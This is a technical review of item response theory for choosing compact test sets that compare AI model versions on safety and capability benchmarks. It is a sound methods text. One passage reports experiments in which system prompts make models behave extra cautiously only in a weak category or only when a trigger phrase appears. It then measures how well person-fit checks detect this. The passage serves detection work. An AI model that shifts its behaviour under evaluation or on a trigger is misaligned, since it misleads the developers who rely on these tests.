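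With few calibration models, estimates of an item's discrimination can be badly wrong. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, with all the safer ones passing and all the others failing, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. To test how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and looked up the same items in the other. Those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, so the highest estimates were mostly due to chance.

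The remedy is a prior, a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely. With a prior on each item's discrimination and intercept, the same items kept 68% and 76%. That is a large improvement, but items picked for having the highest discrimination will probably still do worse on new models than the fit suggests.

### Scoring a new version

The developer now holds the item parameters fixed and runs the new version on some of the items. With the same normal distribution as a prior, the most plausible ability is the value that solves

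$$\sum_j a_j\big(x_j - P_j(\theta)\big) = \theta$$

The left side compares actual with expected passes and gives more weight to items with high discrimination. The right side pulls the estimate towards the calibration average of 0. Here are two versions on four items:

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | pass | fail |
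| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | fail | fail |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | fail | pass |

Both pass two of the four, but A gets an ability of 0.22 and B gets −0.22, because A passed item 2 and B passed the less telling item 4. *Position* (2025) warns that this amounts to a different definition of capability from the pass rate, and that people easily mix the two up. A developer who needs the pass rate on the suite can convert the ability back by averaging the predicted chances over all $N$ items:

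$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j(\hat\theta)$$

The difference between two versions is then the difference between two such averages.

IRT can compare models that were tested on different items, even if the items aren't equally hard. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) drew 50 hard and 50 easy subsets of 100 questions each from every dataset they used, and scored a held-out model on them. The average score varied with the subset and was often far from the full-dataset value, while the range of ability estimates included that value.

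Truong and colleagues also followed four versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The March, June and November 2023 versions had abilities of 0.79, 0.99 and 0.02, and the version labelled 0125 had an ability of −0.63. They date the 0125 version to January 2023, but OpenAI released it in January 2024, so ability rose slightly and then fell over the last two versions. The chance of a safe answer on an item of difficulty 0 fell from 73% for the June 2023 version to 35% for the January 2024 version.

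### Checking the fit

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to results from six safety benchmarks. The root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed pass rates per item was at most 0.04, and ability ranked the language models almost exactly as pass rate did. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence for the fitted models because each item has its own difficulty parameter, which the fit sets to match that item's pass rate.

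As a harder test, Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of their matrix, refitted the model on the rest and predicted the hidden results. The model gave the actual results a probability of 76% on average (geometric mean). Predicting with each item's average pass rate gave 71%, and predicting with the overall average gave 65%. So IRT improved on the item averages by 5 points, about as much as they had improved on the overall average.

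It is essential to compare the model's predictions with those from item averages. Truong and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail, and got 0.83 on hidden cells. They note that much of this came from question difficulty alone, which doesn't show how well the fit distinguishes between models. For a compact set, the relevant test is to hide whole models, because the version under test will be a new row in the matrix.

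### Scores that are not pass or fail

Some judges return a severity grade, and some tests record the probability a model gives to the correct option. Spagliardi and colleagues converted every score to safe or unsafe before fitting. This is simple, but the converted scores can't show that a version's failures have gone from mild to severe. IRT has models for ordered grades and for continuous scores, but they need more parameters per item.

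Takayama and Shimizu show a cheaper way to keep the detail. They put a score $q$ between 0 and 1 straight into the formula for passes and fails, where it contributes

$$q \log P_j(\theta) + (1-q)\log\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

The fit still estimates the right parameters as long as the average score $q$ at a given ability equals $P_j(\theta)$. Ten answers with seven passes can be entered the same way, as a score of 0.7 with a weight of ten. A judge's grade of 0.7 is more doubtful as a score because it doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of a safe answer.

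The probability a model gives the right option fluctuates less than a single pass or fail, so it gives better estimates of item parameters. In the simulations, adding 50 models with probability scores to 100 models with pass-or-fail scores improved these estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with pass-or-fail scores. In real data, however, pass-or-fail scores tended to give higher abilities than probability scores for 22 models that had both on MMLU. A model that puts 60% on the right option gets a probability score of 0.6 but usually a pass-or-fail score of 1. A developer who switches from probability to pass-or-fail scores between versions could mistake this difference for an improvement.

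### Predicting difficulty from the text

A new item has no past results, so Truong and colleagues estimate its difficulty from its wording. They use a language model to convert each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the embedding. The training data came from 172 language models and 22 datasets. Across those datasets, the predicted difficulties fitted the responses about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question.

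This works for difficulty only, because their Rasch model has no discrimination parameter. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) tried to predict both difficulty and discrimination with a 9-billion-parameter model. Predicted difficulty correlated at 0.85 with the calibrated value, but the method recovered discrimination poorly. Text can therefore help a developer estimate a new item's difficulty, but it's a poor guide to how well the item will separate models. The predictions are also based on past models, so an item that exploits a new weakness may look easy because earlier models handled similar wording well.

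### How many calibration models

A language-model suite has thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred test-takers, the models being tested, while educational tests often have the reverse. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations confirm that the error in the item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of calibration models.

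Even if the models' abilities were known exactly, the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty in the one-parameter model would be approximately $1/\sqrt{\sum_i P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}$, where the sum is over calibration models. With 100 models of normally distributed ability, the standard error is about 0.22 for an item that half of them pass. It is about 0.5 for an item that 95% pass, because five failures give little information about the item's difficulty. Discrimination is even harder to estimate from five failures. On a suite where models score 90%, most items are of this second kind.

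In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response matrices based on six common benchmarks and fitted three IRT models with four estimation methods, covering 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large suites. The faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models to calibrate on, or when those models' abilities were far from normally distributed. Both situations are common. A typical collection has a cluster of well-trained commercial models and a scattered tail of small open ones, so their abilities don't follow a normal distribution.

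Studies on real data give mixed evidence about how complex a model to fit. With 172 language models, Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter versions predicted no better than the Rasch model. With about 170, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight safety benchmarks, though the Rasch model scored better on seven of them by BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily. Items probably differ in discrimination, but 170 language models are too few to estimate each item's value well, which would explain both results. A two-parameter model with priors is a reasonable compromise at that size, and the Rasch model is safer with only a few dozen language models.

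*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses only 12 calibration models and includes a check that is easy to copy. It refits the difficulties 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. If dropping one model changes an item's parameters a lot, the developer shouldn't use those parameters to choose items.

### Calibration models that are near-copies

The square-root rule assumes that the calibration models are independent of one another, and they rarely are. Many are retrained copies of the same few base models. Suppose 100 models fall into ten families of ten, and that within a family the results on an item correlate at 0.5 even after allowing for ability. The usual formula for clustered samples gives an effective number of

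$$\frac{100}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 18$$

The true standard errors are then about 2.3 times those the software reports. The item parameters can also be biased. For example, if the models in one large family refuse anything that mentions medicine, items about medicine will seem to measure safety when they mainly identify the family. Takayama and Shimizu found a pattern of this kind when they plotted ability against average score for about 6,500 MMLU entries. Models derived from Mistral formed a separate band.

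Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that no two had results correlating at 0.8 or more, and they still consider the effective number lower than 114. A developer can do the same, and can resample whole families when estimating uncertainty. However, the two versions being compared are near-copies of each other. Calibrating on unrelated models captures the differences between families, which may not be the differences between a model and its next version. The best way to check is with results from earlier pairs of versions, so it makes sense to save some of them for testing.

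### One ability or several

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the number of abilities behind safety behaviour. They estimated one ability per benchmark for each of 134 models with complete scores, then asked how many underlying factors would reproduce the correlations among the eight. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

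| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The third factor is less certain than the other two. They also fitted item response models with several abilities directly to the 5,055 items that still varied among these 134 language models. Adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for unseen language models, a third added about half as much improvement, and a fourth added little. BIC was best with two abilities, and they treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. Truong and colleagues concluded instead that one ability per model is enough across 22 datasets, because separate abilities for each dataset raised their accuracy measure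 only from 0.83 to 0.87. But that measure depends mostly on item difficulty, so adding a second ability would barely change it. The evidence for several abilities is stronger for safety suites.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, while both correlate at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third, and a plain average hides this difference. The average is also harder to estimate from few items. With 25 items chosen one at a time for each model, the ranking on the average of the three benchmarks correlated at 0.79 with the full ranking. Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three measured strictness, raised this to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal helped random samples more than any method of choosing items did. A developer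 should therefore fit and report refusals of harmful requests separately from answers to harmless ones.

Their predictions for unseen models were good but not precise enough to compare versions. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest, over 20 random splits. A fixed 25-item test for each factor had a typical error of 4.7 points for refusal strictness, compared with 6.2 for random items. The corresponding errors were 4.1 and 4.8 for truthfulness, and 6.5 and 6.7 for contextual harm. Choosing about ten items separately for each model cut the error by 18–34% on three benchmarks, compared with ten random items. With 50 items, random samples did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. In the running example, the versions differ by 2 points, and an error of 4.7 points in each version's score would hide that difference unless most of the error were common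 to both.

An item response model with a single ability also misrepresents a change that damages only one category. Suppose every item in the running example has discrimination 1 and difficulty −2.2, so the old version, with ability 0, passes 90%. A drop to 88% corresponds to an ability of −0.2, so the model predicts a drop of 2 points in all twelve categories. One category actually fell by 24 points and the other eleven did not change. Adding abilities helps only if past language models already differed in the way the new version has changed.

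Such a change can still show up as a poor fit. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a model's pattern of passes and fails is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models extremely cautious during a test. When the caution applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, estimated ability moved by just 0.24 to 0.35, but the person-fit check flagged 90% and 97% of the runs. The check is set to flag 10% of normal models. When the caution applied everywhere, it caught only 35% of the runs, while a comparison with the model's earlier ability, using 40 items, caught 84%. A developer should therefore run both checks on each new version. The person-fit rates come from 196 items and barely changed with 100.

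The ability scale can also exaggerate differences among very safe models. On a set of 1,000 red-team dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% and that IRT spread them over abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this spread is extra resolution, as they suggest, because IRT takes account of which items a model fails. But much of it comes from the logistic scale, which puts a score of 99.9% 3.8 units above a score of 95.7%, although the evidence for that gap is one failure versus 43.

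### Odd parameters and wrong answer keys

Item parameters also help find faulty items. A discrimination near zero means that safer models do no better on the item than others. The item's difficulty is then meaningless, because calculating it involves dividing by a number close to zero. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data, 3,697 of 14,042 questions had zero discrimination, including 58 of the 100 on college mathematics. Most of these questions are probably sound. The mathematics questions with a usable difficulty were typically well above the models' average ability, so few models could show any skill. Discrimination depends on the models tested as well as the item, so it can change as models improve.

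A curve that falls as ability rises is more suspicious. If the best models consistently reject the official answer, the answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel built a detector from this idea, using a four-parameter model that adds a ceiling $u_j$, the chance that an extremely able model passes:

$$P_j(\theta) = c_j + (u_j - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

They first estimated the abilities from items that agreed with the overall ranking. Then they fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. After ranking the items by how much better the falling curve fitted the results, they checked the ranking on seven benchmarks against labels that GPT-5.4 produced from arguments by models on both sides. Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95% had a wrong answer key. Among all 874 items that the falling curve fitted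 better, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. For example, one official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

The detector needs a varied panel of models. With 57 models, 97% of its top 100 items were mislabelled, compared with 85% with 15 models and 71% with 7. Listing the items that the ten best models fail most often did nearly as well on the full panel, with 91.5% of the top 200 mislabelled. A developer can make this list in a spreadsheet.

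An item can have a falling curve without containing an error. Land and Bikel found six falling curves among 165 graduate-level science questions that experts had validated. On these, weak models guessed at random while strong ones chose the same tempting wrong option. In a safety suite, an item that tests for needless refusals will also show a falling curve if the developer has fitted it on the same scale as harmful requests. Someone should therefore read each flagged item before deleting it or correcting its key. Any correction must apply to the old version's stored results as well as the new one's, or it will look like a change in behaviour.

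## Selecting test items by the information they carry

Once developers have estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can also use those estimates to choose which items to run. A pass on a very easy item was almost certain beforehand, so it barely changes the estimate of a version's ability. A result on an item that the version has an even chance of passing changes that estimate much more. Fisher information measures this effect.

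### Fisher information and the standard error of ability

Let $x$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the two-parameter model, the log of the result's probability is $x \log P + (1-x)\log(1-P)$. Its slope with respect to ability shows how strongly the result pushes the ability estimate up or down. Since $P$ itself has slope $aP(1-P)$, the terms simplify to

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[x \log P + (1-x)\log(1-P)\big] = a(x-P)$$

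The same term appeared in the equation for scoring a new version. At the true ability it averages zero, and its variance is the item's Fisher information:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

The model assumes that results on different items are independent once ability is fixed, so their information adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is then approximately

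$$SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

Spagliardi and colleagues, who score with a standard normal prior, add 1 to the sum because the prior also carries information.

The table gives the information from two items at three levels of ability.

| | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp item (discrimination 2, difficulty 0) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Hard item (discrimination 1, difficulty 2) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

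A model with ability 2 passes the sharp item 98% of the time, so the result adds little information about the model's ability. Twenty-five sharp items would estimate an ability of 0 with a standard error of 0.2, but an ability of 2 with a standard error of 0.75. Twenty-five hard items would reduce the standard error at ability 2 to 0.4, even though each discriminates only half as well as a sharp item.

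An item gives the most information, $a^2/4$, when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. Doubling the discrimination $a$ quadruples this peak but also narrows it. An item with discrimination 2 gives more information than an equally difficult item with discrimination 1 only for abilities within about 1.7 units of that difficulty. The chance of passing by luck reduces information. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives the three-parameter formula for information as $a^2(P-c)^2(1-P)/\big((1-c)^2P\big)$. With a floor of $c = 0.25$, an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability gives 40% less information than it would with no floor.

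In the running example, suppose again that every item has discrimination 1 and difficulty −2.2, so a version with ability 0 passes 90%. Each item gives 0.09 units of information, and 400 of them give a standard error of 0.17 in ability. That corresponds to 1.5 points of pass rate, the same as the standard error of a plain average over 400 random items. When all items are alike, selecting among them doesn't improve precision. If the suite also contained sharp items, 36 of those would be as precise as the 400.

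The two versions differ by about 0.2 in ability. Getting a 95% interval that just excludes zero would take about 2,000 ordinary items for each version, or about 200 sharp ones. If both versions run on the same items, about 760 ordinary ones are enough. Selecting sharp items could therefore cut the number needed by a factor of about four, provided that the suite has enough of them and that the change between versions really moved the model along the ability scale.

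### Building a fixed short form

A fixed short form is a compact set that the developer chooses once and then runs on every version.

1. Fit the item parameters on most of the calibration models and keep the rest for a check.
2. Drop items with almost constant results or a discrimination near zero, and put those that every model passes on a separate list.
3. Choose the abilities at which the test should be precise, for example those of the calibration models.
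4. Add items according to their information until the set reaches the planned size.
5. Score the models kept for the check on this set, and compare the results with their full-suite scores.

Spagliardi and colleagues tried two rules for step 4. The total-information rule adds up each item's information over the calibration models and takes the items with the highest sums. The marginal-information rule builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors:

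$$\sum_m \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in \text{set}} I_j(\theta_m)}}$$

The total and marginal rules pick different items when, for example, two calibration models have abilities 0 and 2 and the suite has many sharp and many hard items. A sharp item has a total information of 1.07 and a hard one 0.35, so the total rule picks only sharp items. Four of them give standard errors of 0.50 for the weaker model and 1.88 for the stronger. The marginal rule also picks a sharp item first, but the stronger model's ability is then so uncertain that the next two picks are hard items. The fourth pick is another sharp item, which brings the standard errors to 0.67 for the weaker model and 1.25 for the stronger.

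Neither rule guarantees a spread of difficulties, so Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a version with quotas, which sorts the items into quarters by difficulty and takes one from each quarter in turn. The rules also ignore behaviour categories, so in the running example a set of 200 items chosen purely by information might include very few from the damaged category. A quota would guarantee 16 or 17. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends balancing content, because a reduced set can otherwise overemphasise a narrow range of skills.

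The best-known fixed short forms come from *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024). Its later conference version uses results from more than 5,000 models on 28,632 items in six tests of reasoning and knowledge. According to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), *metabench* calculates the spread of each item's results, its difficulty and its correlation with the total score. It then removes items with nearly constant results, very easy items and items with low discrimination, and applies a final filter based on Fisher information.

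### Choosing each item from the answers so far

A fixed form has to serve models of different abilities, so some of its items will be too easy or too hard for any particular model. An adaptive test avoids this by choosing items during the run. Schools and licensing bodies have long used such tests for people, under the name computerized adaptive testing. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the average of the calibration models.
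2. Calculate the information that every unused item would give at the current estimate.
3. Run the item with the most information and score the answer.
4. Update the ability estimate using all the answers so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the test reaches its item budget or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every item has discrimination 1.5 and the difficulties lie half a unit apart. The test starts with an item of difficulty 0. If the version passes, its estimated ability rises to 0.49, and the most informative item left has difficulty 0.5. If it fails that item, the estimate falls to 0.13. The closest unused difficulty is now −0.5, and passing that item raises the estimate to 0.30. After three items the standard error is still 0.63, so the early estimates are only a rough basis for choosing the next item.

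Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, follows this loop with the two-parameter model and a fixed number of items. ATLAS, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the three-parameter model and picks each item at random from the five most informative, which keeps the test from relying on the same few items. It uses at least 30 items, then stops when the standard error reaches a target or after 500 items.

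An adaptive test can only match items to a model if the suite has items at that model's level. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models adaptively, using a bank of 2,815 medical questions. The item parameters came from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The bank's difficulties ran from −1.11 to 1.44, so it had no items at the level of the strongest models, whose abilities were above 2. Those models needed about 70 questions to reach the target precision, while models with abilities near 0 needed about 23. A safety suite on which current models score 90% likewise has few items at their level.

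The adaptive tests were about 98% shorter than the full bank, but most of that reduction came from accepting a less precise estimate. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took an average of 89 items when they were chosen at random and 58 when they were chosen adaptively, with the same item parameters used for scoring. Adaptive selection therefore reduced the number of items by about a third. Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive tests ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is hard to explain because many neighbouring models differ by less than 0.05 in ability, while each estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, so the simulation is more reliable evidence.

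### What adaptive testing costs a comparison of two versions

Two versions start an adaptive test with the same item, but once one passes an item that the other fails, their ability estimates differ and they may get different items from then on. In ATLAS, the random choice among five items makes their tests diverge even sooner. Li and colleagues found that the tests of different models shared only 11–23% of their items on average. Two versions of one model would probably share more because their abilities are close, but much of the pairing would still be lost.

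IRT makes up for part of this loss by accounting for how hard each version's items were. It can't correct for quirks that two versions of one model share, such as a tendency to misread the same prompt. In the running example, separate samples needed about 2.5 times as many items as a shared one for the same precision. An adaptive test that gave the versions different items could increase the number of items needed by up to that factor, which would cancel much of the saving from better selection.

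With adaptive selection, the developer also can't send all the prompts at once, because the choice of each item depends on the previous verdict. If an answer and its verdict take 30 seconds, 60 adaptive items take half an hour, while 400 fixed items can run in parallel and finish in a minute or two. Choosing items in batches of ten shortens the wait but matches the items to the model slightly less well.

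If the old version's results on the full suite are on file, the developer can keep the pairing by running the adaptive test on the new version only, looking up the old version's results on the same items, and scoring both with the same item parameters. The stored results are no longer comparable if the judge or the scoring rules have changed since the old run.

The other remedy is to choose one fixed set for the range of abilities in which both versions are likely to fall. The developer estimates the old version's ability from its full results and applies the marginal rule to, say, that ability and the points half a unit above and below it. With category quotas added, the set can serve several successive versions. The range should be fairly narrow, because the most informative items change with ability. Dhar and colleagues used the two-parameter model to pick the most informative half of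 a set of mathematics problems, once for an ability of −1 and once for +1. Of the items picked at least once, 23% were picked both times, less than the 33% expected for two random halves.

Using a fixed set loses little precision. On AIR-Bench, the ranking of models from six items correlated with the full ranking at 0.91 for Fluid Benchmarking and 0.88 for the fixed set chosen by the marginal rule. With 38 items, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.95. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend fixed sets when comparability between models matters most, and a comparison of two versions is such a case.

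Some adaptive methods choose items to separate models rather than to measure each one. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to scores that aren't pass or fail, and gives most of its items to models whose scores are close. With 2% of the items, its ranking had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking, 0.13 higher than random sampling. Much of the reduction in items comes from quickly settling the order of models whose scores are far apart. Two versions of one model usually have close scores, so a developer comparing them shouldn't expect the same reduction.

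### Results on capability tests

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six language models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They ran between 61 and 94 saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, on six benchmarks. The item parameters came from 102 other models.

They measured rank distance, which is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same capability. They also measured step-to-step variation, which is the total up-and-down movement of the score between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over training. This ratio is about 1 if the score only rises.

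| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random items, pass rate | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Step-to-step variation | Random items, pass rate | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, IRT ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
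| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Successive checkpoints resemble successive versions, so the lower half of the table is more relevant. With 100 items, scoring by ability instead of pass rate barely reduced the variation, but choosing the items adaptively cut it by about two thirds. The fixed sets from metabench, which average 143 items per benchmark, had a variation of 17.9, compared with 5.5 for adaptive tests of the same length. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive one contained 0.01.

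Pretraining is a favourable case, though. The model improves at nearly everything, and its ability ranges so widely that any fixed set of items will fit badly at some stage. A change to a finished model's rules changes the model much less and may affect only one kind of behaviour.

Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on 90% of more than 3,000 finished models from a public leaderboard and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average error in ability, then the average error in the pass rate they reconstructed from it.

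| Benchmark | 100 random items | metabench (93–154 items) | ATLAS (41–70 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.167; 4.9 points | 0.152; 5.4 points | 0.155; 4.8 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.103; 2.1 points | 0.084; 1.7 points | 0.064; 2.3 points |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 0.240; 2.4 points | 0.514; 5.0 points | 0.157; 2.0 points |

ATLAS estimated pass rates about as accurately as 100 random items did, while using 30–60% fewer items. This saving is useful but much smaller than the 90% that Li and colleagues report relative to the full benchmarks. The metabench sets were unreliable. They did best on TruthfulQA but had twice the error of random items on HellaSwag. A second metabench set, with 58 items, missed the HellaSwag pass rate by 11.5 points on average.

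The ATLAS tests in this table stopped once the calculated standard error of ability fell to 0.1. If that figure were right, the average error would be about 0.08, but on WinoGrande and HellaSwag the actual average was about twice that. The formula for the standard error treats the item parameters as exact, but the highest discrimination estimates are often too high. It is therefore safer to measure the error on models kept out of the calibration than to trust the formula.

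Selecting items by discrimination is sometimes no better than selecting them at random. Dhar and colleagues ran about 100 models on mathematics problems in 11 languages and on MMLU questions in seven, and kept the most informative half of the items in each group. They then compared how held-out models ranked on each half with how they ranked on all the items. For the MMLU groups, the median correlation was 1.00 when they calculated information with the Rasch model, which ignores discrimination. It was 0.83 with the two-parameter model and 0.69 with the three-parameter model, compared with about 0.70 for random halves. On the mathematics problems, all of these correlations were at least 0.95.

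Part of the trouble is that the discrimination estimates are unreliable. When Dhar and colleagues fitted the mathematics items separately on two random halves of the models, about 50 in each, the two sets of discriminations correlated at only 0.61. Discrimination also carried over poorly from one language to another, while difficulty carried over fairly well. Selecting by difficulty is therefore safer for a suite in several languages, and it doesn't require IRT. When Dhar and colleagues chose items in one language and tested them in another, selecting by average accuracy worked as well as using the Rasch model.

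In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) present PSN-IRT, a method that uses neural networks to estimate four parameters per item. They fitted it to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They then ranked the stronger models using different sets of items and compared each ranking with one based on human preferences. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.24 both for all the items and for 1,000 random ones. For the items with the most Fisher information, it was 0.71 with 400 items and 0.90 with 1,000.

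Selecting 400 items by discrimination alone did no better than selecting them at random. Those items separated weak models from strong ones, but the strong models all scored the same on them. This happened because an item with a very steep response curve has a narrow information peak, so it gives almost no information about models far above its difficulty.

The improvement from 0.24 to 0.90 is large but rests on few models. The values are consistent with seven models, or 21 pairs, of which the full collection ordered 13 correctly and the 1,000 selected items ordered 20. Each item's four parameters also rest on only 12 results, one from each of 12 models. More importantly for a compact set, matching human preference is a different goal from reproducing the full suite's score. For the reported improvement to be possible, the rankings from the selected items and the full collection must disagree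 on at least seven of the 21 pairs. A developer who wants a smaller substitute for the full suite would count those disagreements as errors.

### Results on safety tests

Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks that are closer to what a developer needs for checking behaviour. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated on the others and measured the correlation between the ten models' ranking from a few items and their ranking by full safety scores. They averaged the correlations over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the number of items at which Fluid Benchmarking first reached a correlation of 0.9 on each benchmark. It never reached 0.9 on SafetyBench, where they stopped at about 3,000 items.

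| Benchmark | Full size | Items run | Fluid Benchmarking | Marginal information | Total information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (adversarial prompts) | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (hostile dialogues) | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
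| SimpleSafetyTests (harmful requests) | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, six items out of 5,694 were enough, but the advantage over random items shrank as more items were used. With 38 items, random selection reached 0.93 against 0.94 for Fluid Benchmarking, and by about 50 items the methods performed equally well. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items. Fluid Benchmarking selects these first, and a larger random sample includes some of them by chance.

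Random items did as well as selected ones on HarmBench and clearly better on SafetyBench, where about 556 of them reached 0.9. Scoring random items by IRT ability also gave 0.97 with 3,000 items, so the problem was the selection, not the ability scale. Adding difficulty quotas raised the marginal rule from 0.82 to 0.91. Selection probably did poorly because there were few calibration models. Only 29 models had SafetyBench results, which left 19 after the split to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items.

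Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between items before selecting them, since selection has little benefit when items are equally informative. This first check is sensible but unreliable. Discrimination varied a lot on SafetyBench, where selection was the worse method, and least on SimpleSafetyTests, where selection was clearly the better one.

A correlation of 0.9 among ten assorted models is also a weak standard for comparing versions. Even if six items each provided information of 1.0, the standard error of ability would be 0.41, twice the difference between the two versions in the running example.

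### Why the pass rate on selected items is biased

The share of informative items that a version passes doesn't estimate its pass rate on the suite, because those items aren't representative of the suite. In the running example, a version with ability 0 passes 90% of the ordinary items but only half of the sharp ones.

Dhar and colleagues measured this bias by comparing each model's accuracy on the most informative half of the items with its accuracy on all of them. On MMLU, the half chosen with the Rasch model understated accuracy by 6.5 points on average. Under the Rasch model, the most informative items are those with an even chance of a pass, and these were harder than average because most of the questions were easy for the models tested. The half chosen with the two-parameter model overstated accuracy by 8.0 points, because models tended to score well on the most discriminating items.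 On held-out models, the overstatement was 10.0 points with the two-parameter model and 18.1 points with the three-parameter model. No standard correction would work, because the direction of the bias depends on the statistical model.

Raw accuracy is even more misleading when each model gets its own items. In the medical tests by Zheng and colleagues, a Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters answered 72.8% of the full bank correctly, and one with 3 billion answered 46.1%. On the adaptive tests, the large model scored 56.3% and the small one 62.5%. The ability estimates still ranked the large model higher, at 0.84 against −0.24.

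Comparing two versions on the same selected items gives the right direction for the change in score but the wrong size. A fall in ability from 0 to −0.2 lowers the chance of passing a sharp item from 50% to 40%, so the score on a set of sharp items would drop by 10 points when the drop on the full suite is 2. Weighting can't correct this, because the items left out had no chance of being selected.

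The developer should instead convert each version's ability to a predicted pass rate on the full suite and compare those rates. The accuracy of the predictions depends on the item parameters, including those of items that neither version ran. Li and colleagues converted abilities to pass rates in a similar way, with errors of 2 to 5 points. Errors that large would hide a 2-point drop if they were independent for the two versions. Much of the error is more likely to cancel if both versions run the same items.

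## Choosing representative test items and predicting the rest

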